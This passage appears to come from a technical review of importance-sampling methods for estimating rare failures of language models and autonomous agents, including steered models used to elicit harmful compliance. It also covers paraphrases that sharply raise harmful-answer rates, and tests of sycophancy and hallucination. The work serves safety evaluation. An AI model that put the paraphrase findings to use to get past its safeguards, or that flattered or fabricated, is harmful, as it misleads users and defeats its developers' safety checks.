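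The floor also affects how poorly naive Monte Carlo seems to perform, because the accuracy measure is the average log ratio to the direct count. With 500 samples and a failure probability of one in a thousand, 61% of naive estimates are zero. Each zero counts as an error of three orders of magnitude with a floor of 10⁻⁶, but would count as an error of one order of magnitude with a floor of 10⁻⁴. Part of the measured advantage of importance sampling therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of floor.

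Still, the agreement on the checkable requests is evidence that steering doesn't usually miss a mode with most of the failure probability. If it did, the estimates would have been far too low for many requests with dozens or hundreds of harmful direct answers, and for most they were not. For failures with a probability of about one in a thousand or more, one steered proposal seems to cover the main ways these models fail, even on requests that were not used to tune it.

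The same may not hold for rarer failures. Safety training probably acts most strongly on requests that a model almost always refuses, so a proposal has to differ more from the target to comply with them.

### Estimates that direct sampling cannot check

Some published estimates are far too small to confirm with 10,000 samples. For one request, 500 weighted samples gave 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.1-8B and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The zero probably means only that the sample contained no harmful answer.

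Even a direct count of zero would be consistent with a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 60 million times the Phi-4 estimate. Phi-4 may be that safe on this request, or the proposal may have produced only harmful answers that Phi-4 would almost never write and missed the more likely ones. Either would produce the same very low estimate. As explained earlier, a low estimate is weaker evidence than a high one.

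These values come from an experiment in which Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, then estimated the failure probability of each paraphrase. For the request above, the most harmful paraphrases had estimates of 1.5 × 10⁻³ for Phi-4, 1.4 × 10⁻³ for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.14 for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewording the request therefore changed the Phi-4 estimate by a factor of 300 million.

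Direct sampling supports the high estimates. With 100 samples for each request in a subset of 100, the original wording produced a harmful answer for 11% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 5% on Phi-4 and 17% on Qwen2.5-7B. The worst paraphrase raised these figures to 61%, 31% and 64%. Small changes in wording can clearly make failures much more common, but the size of the increase is less certain because it depends on a starting value that nobody has checked.

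Angell and colleagues also use the estimates to predict the worst failure probability among n new requests. If F(τ) is the fraction of requests with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one new request exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases, and the predictions closely matched the estimates for the remaining 70%. Both sets of estimates came from importance sampling, so this test would not reveal an error common to both. If they split the paraphrases at random without keeping each request's versions together, as their description suggests, most requests had paraphrases in both sets, which also weakens the test.

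The forecast is less sensitive to missed modes when τ is high, since it doesn't matter whether a request far below τ has a probability of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻¹². However, underestimates near τ can lower the forecast. If 1% of requests have probabilities above τ, the chance that 100 new requests include at least one of them is 63%. If the estimates wrongly place half of that 1% below τ, the forecast falls to 39%.

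### Sycophancy and hallucination

Angell and colleagues also tested two failures that don't involve harmful requests, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). For each they used 20 innocent but leading questions, such as one about an animal that does not exist, and two target models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They prompted the target model to produce answers with and without the trait, then derived the steering direction from those answers.

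A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50. The coherence requirement excludes garbled text, which strong steering can produce. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two failures.

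The method therefore works for more than refusal, but its estimates were again checked against 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues chose questions that produce these failures often enough to check, and they note that a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing either one.

Yang and colleagues object that the method depends on having examples of the failure, which may themselves be rare. In these experiments the examples came from steered or specially prompted models, so they were easy to obtain. The objection would be more serious for a failure that no such model produces.

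### Results from other groups

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran the official code of Angell and colleagues with its default settings as a baseline for their own method. They used 768 samples to tune the proposal and 256 for each estimate, and repeated this five times. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of StrongREJECT request, with 10,000 direct samples as the reference.

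| Kind of request | Harmful answers from the target | Harmful answers from the proposal | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 1.79% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 2.13% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% |

Two estimates are too low and one is too high. On two of the three kinds of request, the supposedly unsafe proposal model failed less often than the target. An average run contained about six harmful answers for disinformation, five for hate and harassment, and one for illegal goods. If Liu and colleagues had drawn all 1,024 samples from the target, they would have expected about 27, 39 and 3 harmful answers, respectively.

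With so few failures, chance could explain much of the error, although the shortfall for hate and harassment is more than twice the reported scatter between runs. The results show that tuning can select a proposal no better than the target. They provide little evidence about whether a strongly steered proposal would miss failure modes, because this one hardly increased the failure rate.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues is closer to that question. The target was a small model trained on children's stories, and a classifier scored each story for toxicity. They tuned a proposal for scores of at least 5, where the failure probability was 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, and the average estimate was within about 3% of the direct count. They then reused the same samples for lower thresholds, so milder stories also counted as failures. The estimates were too low by 20% at a threshold of 4.5, 36% at 4 and 58%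 at 3.

They explain this by noting that an ideal proposal for the original event would give the milder stories zero probability. A real proposal usually gives them some probability, so the problem is more likely under-coverage than missing support. The same could happen on StrongREJECT if an evaluator tuned a proposal for judge scores of 0.75 and later counted 0.5 as harmful.

Pernice and Aranguri tested importance sampling with no tuning, using Qwen 3 4B as the target and a version of it with the refusal direction completely removed as the proposal. From HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, they took prompts that had produced no compliant answer in 100 samples. They then measured how well each method ranked prompts that produced at least one such answer in 100,000 samples above those that produced none. Importance sampling did worse than their own method, which extrapolates the failure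 rate from blends of the two models, and self-normalised importance sampling did worse still.

This fits the finding that too much steering hurts, although different steering strengths were not compared. The test measures only ranking, so it can't show whether the estimates were too low. Multiplying every estimate by 0.01 would leave the score unchanged.

### Errors of the judge

In all these experiments the same judge labels the weighted samples and the direct ones. Agreement between the two shows that the sampling works, but it can't show that the judge is right. With exact weights, both estimates have the expected value

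μ − (probability of harmful answers the judge misses) + (probability of harmless answers it flags),

where all the probabilities are the target's. For a rare failure, false alarms are the more serious error. If the judge misses a fifth of the harmful answers, the estimate falls by a fifth. But if it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵, the estimate becomes 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times too high.

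Judge errors add the same expected amount to both estimates, but they affect finite samples differently. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 in the two-mode example, a direct sample of 10,000 answers contains about one false alarm, which adds 10⁻⁴ to the estimate. A weighted sample of 1,000 contains about 500 refusals, so 95% of such samples contain no false alarm. In the other 5%, a false alarm with a weight of 2 adds 0.002, which also averages to 10⁻⁴ across all samples. The weighted estimate will therefore usually be lower than the direct one, even if the proposal covers every real failure.

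The judge can also make mistakes on text that only the proposal tends to write. For example, it may flag odd or broken sentences from a strongly steered model. These raise the proposal's apparent failure rate but barely change the estimate, because their importance weights are usually tiny. A proposal could therefore appear to fail often and still give an estimate near 10⁻¹², because the target would almost never produce most of the text the judge flags.

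Angell and colleagues do not measure how often their judge is wrong. To find false alarms in a weighted estimate, an evaluator can start with the flagged answers that have the largest weights, since they contribute most. Missed harm is harder to find because the evaluator has to read answers the judge passed, and most samples contain too many of those to read.

### Errors in the weights

Even with a perfect judge, the weights may be wrong, because the target's failure probability depends partly on its sampling settings. Angell and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, but a deployed model may use a lower temperature or discard unlikely tokens. If mode B depends on one token with a probability of 1 in 12,500 after a refusal, top-p sampling with a cut-off of 0.95 will almost certainly discard that token. The deployed model would then never fail in this way, and an estimate made at temperature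 1 without truncation would overstate its failure probability.

Two programs running the same model can also compute different probabilities for the same text. Researchers have studied this mainly in reinforcement learning, where one program generates text quickly and another computes the training updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the mismatch to differences in low-level routines, numerical precision and the order in which the programs add numbers. It notes that the problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks are used.

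*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, also from 2026, compares two such programs running Qwen3-8B with identical weights. They gave different probabilities to the same tokens, and at some positions the most probable token differed. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reported probabilities may not match the distribution the program sampled from, for example after top-p truncation.

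An evaluator who generates answers with one program and scores them with another can run into all these problems. As the first section explained, errors in the same direction accumulate quickly over a long answer. Errors that average zero can also bias the estimate, because a weight is the exponential of a sum. Suppose the log of each token's ratio has an independent, roughly normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, a figure chosen for illustration. Over 500 tokens, the average factor by which the errors multiply a weight is

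e^(500 × 0.05² / 2) = e^0.625 ≈ 1.9.

The median factor is still 1, since overestimates and underestimates are equally common, but the overestimates are larger. The average factor is only 1.06 for 50 tokens but about 12 for 2,000 tokens. More samples do not remove this bias. Because the bias is upward, it can hide an underestimate. For example, if a proposal misses half the failure probability and its weights are inflated by a factor of 1.9, the estimate will be 95% of the true value.

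If the target's probabilities are wrong, the estimator is unbiased for a slightly different model, the one the scoring program computes. That program's probabilities still add up to 1 at each step, so the errors on the target's own text average slightly below zero, at about −0.00125 per token, which cancels the inflation over all outputs. Errors in the proposal's probabilities don't cancel this way, so the evaluator should record those probabilities from the program that drew the tokens.

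Checking that the weights average 1 can miss this problem when harmless answers are short and harmful ones are long. In the example, the errors would inflate the average weight of a 30-token refusal by only 4%, which is close to the random variation in a sample of 1,000, but would make the weights of 500-token harmful answers 1.9 times too large on average.

A better test is to set the steering strength to zero and run the whole procedure on harmless requests that need long answers. The proposal and the target are then the same model, so every weight should be exactly 1, and any deviation comes from the software or the settings.

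## Tests that learn where to look from other agents and simulators

These software errors arise because the proposal model generates the outputs, so the evaluator has to compare two models' probabilities for the same text. The evaluator can avoid this comparison by using an auxiliary model only to choose the situations in which to test the target, which then produces its own actions. Each weight corrects for the choice of situation, and the target itself produces every failure in the sample.

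In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) introduced a method of this kind for agents that learn by trial and error. They trained a failure predictor on weaker agents, which fail more often, and used it to choose starting conditions for testing the final agent. If the final agent fails where the weaker ones did not, the estimated failure rate can be too low, for the same reason as in the two-mode example.

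### The square-root rule

Let p(x) be the ordinary probability of situation x, and f*(x) the probability that the agent fails in it. The outcome stays random even when x is fixed, because chance affects both the agent and its environment. If q(x) is the proposal's probability of choosing x, a failure there has weight p(x)/q(x). The mean of the estimate is μ for any q that can choose every situation in which the agent can fail, so the best q is the one that minimises the mean square of the weighted terms:

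Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)]² · f*(x) = Σ p(x)² f*(x) / q(x).

Writing p√f* as (p√f*/√q) · √q and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ p² f*/q ≥ (Σ p√f*)²,

with equality when q is proportional to p√f*. The best proposal therefore multiplies each situation's ordinary probability by the square root of its failure probability. If every situation either always or never leads to failure, the square root changes nothing, and the rule gives the perfect proposal from the first section, which produces only failures.

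Sampling in proportion to f* itself has the same variance as naive Monte Carlo if failure is possible in every situation. Substituting q = p f*/μ gives a mean square of μ times the share of situations in which failure is possible, and the mean square of naive Monte Carlo is μ. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is hard and leads to failure 10% of the time, while all the others lead to failure once in 100,000 times. Sampling in proportion to f* runs 91% of the tests in hard situations, whereas the square-root rule runs 9% there and has a ninth of the variance. The difference in a typical run is smaller, since failures in the easy situations make up only 9% of the total.

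To apply the rule, Uesato and colleagues draw an ordinary situation and keep it with probability √f, where f is the predictor's estimate of f*. They run the agent only in the situations they keep, and each failure adds 1/√f to a total. They then divide the total by the number of tests and multiply it by the average of √f over many ordinary situations. Computing that average takes little compute because the agent doesn't have to run. The predictor may be poor, but f must never be zero where the agent can fail. Only relative scores matter, because multiplying every f by the same constant changes neither the choice of situations nor the estimate.

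### Learning from weaker agents

The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough failures for training a predictor. In one of the two test domains, the agent controls a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore used the failures that occurred during training, when the agent was less skilled and often acted with added random noise. The predictor received the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of noise. In the other domain, a car had to follow a randomly generated track without hitting a wall, and 12 numbers described each track.

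| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to find one failure, naive | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Median episodes to find one failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes for an estimate within a factor of 3 in 95% of runs, naive | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| The same, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Episodes behind the reference probability | 5 million | 20 million |

The predictor reduces the work of finding a failure by a factor of up to 3,100, but reduces the work of estimating the failure probability by a factor of only 14 to 34. A search can stop at the first failure it finds, whereas an estimate needs samples of every important kind of failure.

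Uesato and colleagues take these savings as evidence of good coverage, because vastly undersampled failures would greatly increase the variance. But they measured how often estimates fell outside a factor of 3. Like the log-error standards discussed earlier, this measure allows a predictor to miss almost two-thirds of the failure probability in nearly every run. They report that their method also beat naive Monte Carlo at stricter and looser factors. The results therefore rule out vast undersampling of failures in these two domains, but still allow substantial gaps.

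### When the final agent fails in new situations

The method assumes that the weaker agents' failures are related to the final agent's. Uesato and colleagues consider an ideal case in which the probability of failure in situation x is g(x) · h(agent), so the same situations are hardest for every agent and agents differ only in how often they fail overall. If the weaker agents fail r times as often, the predictor learns g about r times faster. They acknowledge that real agents don't follow this formula exactly, and that the approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures are nothing like those of the earlier agents.

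In one comparison, they restarted the final agent from the exact conditions in which it had failed during training. For the humanoid, this cut the median search from 110,000 episodes to 10,000, whereas the predictor needed only 33. For one of five agents, none of the old conditions produced a failure. In driving, fewer than 20 of the training tracks could occur in the test distribution, and none of those caused a crash. Training had removed many individual failures, but the general features of a difficult pose or track apparently still helped predict new ones.

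Those features can change too. Suppose early driving agents crashed on sharp bends but took gentle bends slowly and safely. The final agent has almost mastered sharp bends but now takes gentle ones too fast.

| Tracks | Share of all tracks | Predictor's score | Final agent's crash rate | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bends | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 97% |
| Gentle bends | 1% | 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 0.03% |
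| Others | 98% | 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 3% |

The true crash probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and gentle bends account for ten-elevenths of it. A run of ten thousand directed tests produces about ten crashes on sharp bends but includes only about three tests on gentle bends. In 97% of such runs, no crash occurs on a gentle bend, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁵, eleven times too low, with a relative standard error of about 32%. Ten thousand naive tests would include at least one gentle-bend crash 63% of the time. If training had removed all the sharp-bend crashes, 97% of the directed runs would contain no crashes.

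Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that, with limited samples, the estimator will often be too low if the predictor underestimates the chance of failure in some situations. They argue that a directed search is still a large improvement, because naive testing has little chance of finding any failure on a practical budget. This is a good argument for using the predictor to find failures, but a weaker one for using it to estimate how often they occur, because a precise but low estimate is more misleading than a sample with no failures.

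They also note that the predictor usually overestimates failure probabilities because it learned from weaker agents. This helps only if it overestimates the neglected situations more than the rest, since scaling every estimate by the same factor leaves the sampling unchanged. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that compares each pose with those from training and gives a higher score when none are similar. If this raised the score of every track except the sharp bends to 10⁻⁴, a run of 10,000 tests would include a gentle-bend crash 54% of the time. In the hypothetical case, though, the earlier agents had driven many gentle bends safely, so the predictor would probably still give them low scores.

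Another safeguard is to run naive tests alongside the directed ones and use the naive estimate if it is based on several failures. With a threshold of three failures and 10,000 naive tests per run, this would replace the low estimate in only 10% of runs. The earlier check, which weights known failures as if the proposal had produced them, does better because a single gentle-bend crash from the naive tests would have a weight of about 33, compared with 0.01 for a sharp-bend crash.

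The same check can measure how many failures two agents share. The humanoid reference run must contain at least about 100 failures to reach its stated precision. If the predictor gave adequate scores to all 100 failures in a random sample, we could be 95% confident that it neglects less than about 3% of failures. With 30 failures, that limit would be about 10%.

An agent's failure rate need not decline steadily during training. Uesato and colleagues ran 160,000 episodes on each of 50 versions of a humanoid agent and found that later versions were not always more reliable. Some of this variation is chance, because the best versions would fail only once or twice in that many episodes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every later agent is a safer version of an earlier one.

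Vehicle testers face the same problem when they select critical scenarios using surrogate models, which are simplified stand-ins for the vehicle under test. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that the surrogate usually performs differently from the real vehicle, so the selected scenarios can be a poor choice. It proposes testing the real vehicle, updating the surrogate with the results and revising the selection. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) reserves a share of the tests for exploration.

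### Missed regions in simulators

Many simulators represent a situation as a list of numbers with a known distribution, such as the accelerations of the car ahead. Failures occupy regions in the space of these lists, and researchers call the most likely point in each region a dominating point. A common proposal shifts the sampling distribution towards these points. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove that a proposal that misses a dominating point can give an estimate of the failure probability that is far too low but looks precise.

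In their example, X is a standard normal variable, and failure means X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3. The proposal is a normal distribution centred on γ. The estimate settles near the probability of the right-hand region alone. The table gives values for γ = 4. With 10,000 samples, the estimated relative standard error is about 2% in every row.

| Left-hand threshold | Share of failure probability missed | Typical estimate | Samples for an exact relative standard error of 100% |
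|---|---|---|---|
| −3.6 | 83% | 6 times too low | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| −4 | 50% | half the true value | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| −4.4 | 15% | 15% too low | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| −8 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total | correct | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |

At a threshold of −3.6, the proposal reaches the left-hand region about once in 7 × 10¹³ samples. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the result much as Choi and Glynn do, as an underestimate of the event's probability.

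The last row supports the opposite case, which several of the same researchers made that year in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021). They argue that missing a minor region is often harmless at realistic sample sizes, even though it makes the variance enormous. They prove that, under standard assumptions about how probabilities shrink as an event becomes rarer, a proposal aimed only at the most likely failure points is enough, provided the sample is not so large that it begins to include the minor regions.

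One of their tests adds random noise to the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and estimates how often a small neural network misreads it. A week of computation found the 100 most likely failure points, but more remained. Estimates that used between 1 and 41 points hardly differed, and they agreed with the estimates from 10 million naive samples wherever naive sampling found enough failures to compare.

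In another test, the failure is a random walk crossing a threshold within ten steps, and it has ten dominating points. A proposal aimed only at the main point gave nearly the same estimates as proposals aimed at all ten, even though the other nine account for 15% to 26% of the probability. About 0.4% to 1.4% of its samples landed in the neighbouring regions, or roughly 40 to 140 in a run of 10,000. A proposal can therefore omit a dominating point and still cover the failures around it if the regions are close enough together.

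Bai and colleagues present their criterion as a complement to the variance and consider it safer to cover every dominating point when feasible. Their argument also requires knowing which region is most likely. It gives no reason to trust the estimate in the two-mode example or the gentle-bend case, where the proposal concentrates on the smaller part of the failure probability.

### A deliberately high estimate

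Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the failure probability to guard against missed failure regions. They assume that failure is monotone, meaning that if a situation leads to failure, so does any situation at least as extreme in every coordinate. Suppose the coordinates are how hard and how long the car ahead brakes. If the following car copes with braking of strength 6 for three seconds, it must also cope with any braking that is no harder and no longer, so each safe test rules out failure in a whole rectangle of situations.

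The procedure has two stages:

1. Test a set of situations on the real system and label each as safe or a failure. Treat everything outside the cleared rectangles as a possible failure. Under the monotonicity assumption, this enlarged set contains every real failure.
2. Find the dominating points of the enlarged set and estimate its probability with a proposal that covers all of them.

The result is too high on average by the probability of the safe situations in the enlarged set. This bias is deliberate. More samples in the second stage do not remove it, but more safe tests near the boundary in the first stage can reduce it. The rectangles also give the set a jagged edge with many unnecessary dominating points, so Arief and colleagues train a neural network to learn a smoother boundary. They adjust its threshold until the region it classifies as safe lies entirely inside the rectangles.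 In a car-following test, this reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42.

The comparison used a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points and probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. A simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one of the points, and its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A splitting method's estimates were 30% to 40% too low. The upper bounds stayed above the true value, even though their first-stage samples came from the same faulty cross-entropy run.

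Naive Monte Carlo produced no crashes in the car-following test, so there was no reference probability. Arief and colleagues inferred that the simple cross-entropy and splitting estimates were too low because two other methods gave higher ones. They describe this task as nearly monotone, so the formal guarantee does not strictly apply. For tasks that are not monotone, they suggest learning a representation in which failure is monotone, but leave that to future work.

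Inequalities that limit how far an average is likely to fall below its mean can also provide a bound. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with finite-sample guarantees of this general type. Such guarantees don't require monotonicity, but they depend on the largest possible weight. In the gentle-bend case that weight is about 33, and Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only this maximum, would add 0.4 to an estimate from 10,000 tests. The bound would be valid but too loose to be useful for a crash probability of 10⁻⁴.

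### More flexible samplers

Recent work tries to design proposals that reach all the failure regions from the start. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) samples each disturbance from a proposal that depends on the system's current state. Its simplest task is a pendulum that can fall left or right. A proposal that ignores the state learned to push in only one direction, while the state-dependent one learned to push the pendulum further whichever way it was already leaning.

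Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, combine several normal distributions that each vary mainly along a few directions. These have far fewer parameters to fit than unrestricted normal distributions, which become unreliable when a situation has dozens or hundreds of coordinates. The table gives the average error relative to a naive Monte Carlo reference and the reported spread between runs.

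| Study | System | Comparison method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delecki and colleagues | Pendulum | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% |
| Delecki and colleagues | Aircraft collision avoidance | −91% ± 10% | −5% ± 27% |
| Kruse and colleagues | Four-branch test function, 40 dimensions | −99.7% ± 0.6% | −2.4% ± 1.8% |
| Kruse and colleagues | F-16 ground collision avoidance, 202 dimensions | −99.9% ± 0.0% | −49% ± 62% |

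Several of the worst underestimates have almost no spread. Missed modes cannot explain all of them, because the four branches of the test function are equally likely. If a proposal missed three branches but covered the fourth properly, its estimate would be only 75% too low. The rest of the shortfall must come from poor weights within the regions the proposal did reach, the gradual kind of mismatch that grows with dimension.

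Even the new method did poorly on the F-16 task. The failure probability was 6 × 10⁻⁴, so naive Monte Carlo with the same 69,000 samples would have produced about 42 failures and a relative standard error of 15%. A coverage score was also misleading. It measures how many real failures have a generated sample nearby, and the highest score on this task, 0.89, went to a proposal whose estimate was 99.8% too low. Kruse and colleagues found that the unrestricted mixtures produced only aerodynamic stalls and no collisions with the ground.

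*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two related search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures where Monte Carlo testing found none. Earlier demonstrations used simple academic driving models. A search that finds failures efficiently can still miss important kinds of failure, as the gap between search and estimation in the humanoid results illustrates.

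### From physical states to text

The sampling scheme of Uesato and colleagues would carry over to language models fairly easily. An evaluator could draw prompts from usage logs, keep each with probability √f and run the target on those kept. The evaluator doesn't need to know the probability of a prompt or of the answer's tokens, so an ordinary chat window is enough. The weight depends only on the prompt's score and doesn't grow with the length of the answer.

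The possible saving depends on how unevenly failures are spread over prompts. Even a perfect predictor can reduce the mean square only by a factor of

μ / (average of √f*)².

If every prompt has the same failure probability, this equals 1 and the predictor saves nothing. If one prompt in 10,000 always causes a failure and the others never do, it equals 10,000. The method therefore can't help with a single fixed prompt, as in the two-mode example, where only the answer is random.

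Learning a good predictor is likely to be harder for text. Two tracks with similar numbers usually pose similar problems, so the outcome on one helps predict the outcome on the other. But the paraphrase experiment of Angell and colleagues suggests that prompts with nearly the same meaning can have very different failure probabilities, so a predictor may rate a wording as harmless when the target handles it badly.

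The upper bound of Arief and colleagues has no obvious counterpart in text. Prompts have no natural order in which one is more extreme than another in every respect, so a safe answer to one prompt does not guarantee a safe answer to any other. There is also no known geometry in which an optimiser could list the dominating points. Many of the simulator methods also need a measure of how close each test came to failure, such as the distance between two cars. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) makes this objection to the method of Arief and colleagues, since the system it studies reports only whether a failure occurred. The classifier in Arief and colleagues' method needs only yes-or-no labels, but the samplers that supply its training points usually need graded scores. A judge can score text, but a firm refusal may get the same score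 whether or not the model was close to complying.

*Bayesian Safety Validation* instead fits a fast surrogate model to a small number of real tests and runs the importance sampling on the surrogate. This suits slow simulators, but the estimate then describes the surrogate's failures. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that a failing region is safe, more sampling on the surrogate will not correct the error. The method of Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, runs the real agent in every test.

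It is also less clear how far language models share failures than how far successive versions of one driving agent do. Developers often train a new version on the harmful prompts that worked against the old one, which could remove the old failures and leave others. Pernice and Aranguri's blends give some grounds for optimism, since the failure rate changed smoothly between a model and its less safe version, but the less safe version was a direct alteration of the same model.

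Weaker models can also fail too widely to be informative. In the counts by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B answered almost every request harmfully at least once, while Olmo-3-7B did so for fewer than a fifth. Llama must therefore have failed on nearly every request that Olmo failed on, but also on nearly every request that Olmo always refused. A predictor would have to learn from how often the weaker model fails on each request, and those rates would help only if they rank the requests in roughly the same order as the target's.

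## Corrections, and what each leaves unrepaired

Samples selected without using the predictor or the proposal help protect against both a predictor that ranks requests in the wrong order and a proposal that misses a failure mode. The simplest way to get them is to draw a fixed share of the outputs from the target itself.

### Mixing in the target

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommended including the target as one component of the proposal. Before each output, the evaluator picks the target with probability α and the original proposal otherwise, and the chosen model writes the whole output. This defensive mixture gives an output the probability

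m(y) = α p(y) + (1 − α) q(y),

and the output's weight is p(y)/m(y), whichever model wrote it. Since m(y) is at least αp(y), no weight can exceed 1/α. The mean of w²Φ is then at most μ/α, so for a rare failure the variance is at most about 1/α times that of naive Monte Carlo. In other words, n samples from the mixture are never much worse than αn samples from the target.

The table applies a 10% share to the two-mode example.

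| | Original proposal | Mixture, α = 0.1 | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of mode B | 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weight of a B failure | 80 | 9.0 | 1 |
| Variance relative to naive Monte Carlo | 64 | 7.2 | 1 |
| Runs of 1,000 with a B failure | 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Typical estimate without a B failure | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| Typical estimate with one B failure | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

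The variance falls ninefold, but more than 99% of runs still give an estimate five times too low. Only about 100 of the 1,000 outputs in a run come from the target, and those include a B failure in fewer than 1% of runs.

If q(B) were exactly zero, the original estimator would have a bias of −8 × 10⁻⁵ at any sample size. The mixture removes this bias because the samples drawn from the target can include every failure the target can produce, provided they use the target's own sampling settings and length limit. At ordinary sample sizes, however, the estimate would still typically be too low.

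Mixing in samples from the target works best on the tiny modes that inflate the variance without affecting typical runs. In the earlier example, such a mode made an otherwise good proposal's variance about 1,000 times that of naive Monte Carlo. Drawing 10% of the samples from the target reduces the variance to about 1/90 of naive Monte Carlo's. Without the tiny mode, the same 10% share raises the good proposal's relative standard error at 1,000 samples only from 9.5% to 10%.

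A cap on the weights also makes finite-sample guarantees possible, which is why *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* uses a defensive mixture. The target's share of the mixture, α, limits how strong the guarantee can be. Multiplying each term wΦ by α puts it between 0 and 1, with mean αμ. When the estimate is close to zero, the standard bound for such variables excludes failure probabilities above about 3/(αn) at 95% confidence. For 1,000 samples and α = 0.1, this limit is 3%, the same as 100 harmless answers sampled directly from the target would give.

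*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) protects the proposal without a fixed component by constraining the spread of every component in a learned mixture of normal distributions. All the components can then move towards the failures while keeping sufficiently heavy tails. This should help with failures near those already found, but a separate mode far away would still get very little probability. Text also has no obvious equivalent of the constraint, except perhaps a higher sampling temperature.

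### Mixing token by token

The cap of 1/α holds only if the evaluator chooses one model to generate the whole output. An evaluator might instead mix the two models' probabilities at every token, as Angell and colleagues do in one of their settings. Each token's ratio is then at most 1/α, but the ratios multiply, so an output of k tokens can have a weight of up to (1/α)ᵏ. For α = 0.1 and 50 tokens, this is 10⁵⁰. Even if the target supplies 90% of the mixture, the limit for 200 tokens is about 1.4 billion.

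In the two-mode example, the models differ mainly at the opening and at the turn from refusing to complying. If they agree everywhere else, mixing at each token with α = 0.1 gives mode B a probability of 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ and a weight of about 15, above the whole-output cap of 10.

Letting the target finish the answer also limits the product of token ratios, because every token the target writes has a ratio of 1. Suppose the proposal writes only the opening and refuses half the time, and the target then goes on to comply after one in 12,500 of those refusals, its usual rate. Mode B then has a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and a weight of 2, and the variance is only 1.6 times that of naive Monte Carlo. But only about 4% of runs of 1,000 answers contain a B failure.

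The switch has removed the effect of the proposal's low probability of complying after a refusal, but B is still half as likely as under the target. An early switch also can't make late failures more common. A more flexible rule is to follow the proposal until the running product of ratios passes a chosen limit and then switch. The weight stays fixed after the switch, so if the evaluator also mixes at each token, the weight can't exceed the limit by more than a factor of 1/α.

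### Pooling several proposals

To make B common, the evaluator needs a proposal that produces it. Suppose a second model gives B failures in half its answers and A failures in one in a million. The evaluator draws 500 answers from each model and gives each answer the weight

w(y) = p(y) / [½ q₁(y) + ½ q₂(y)].

Both modes now have a probability of about 0.25 in the pooled sample. Each A failure has a weight of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and each B failure has a weight of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, so about 250 of each give an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ + 8 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴. The relative standard error is about 4%. Counting failures in the target's own answers would require about six million answers to reach the same precision.

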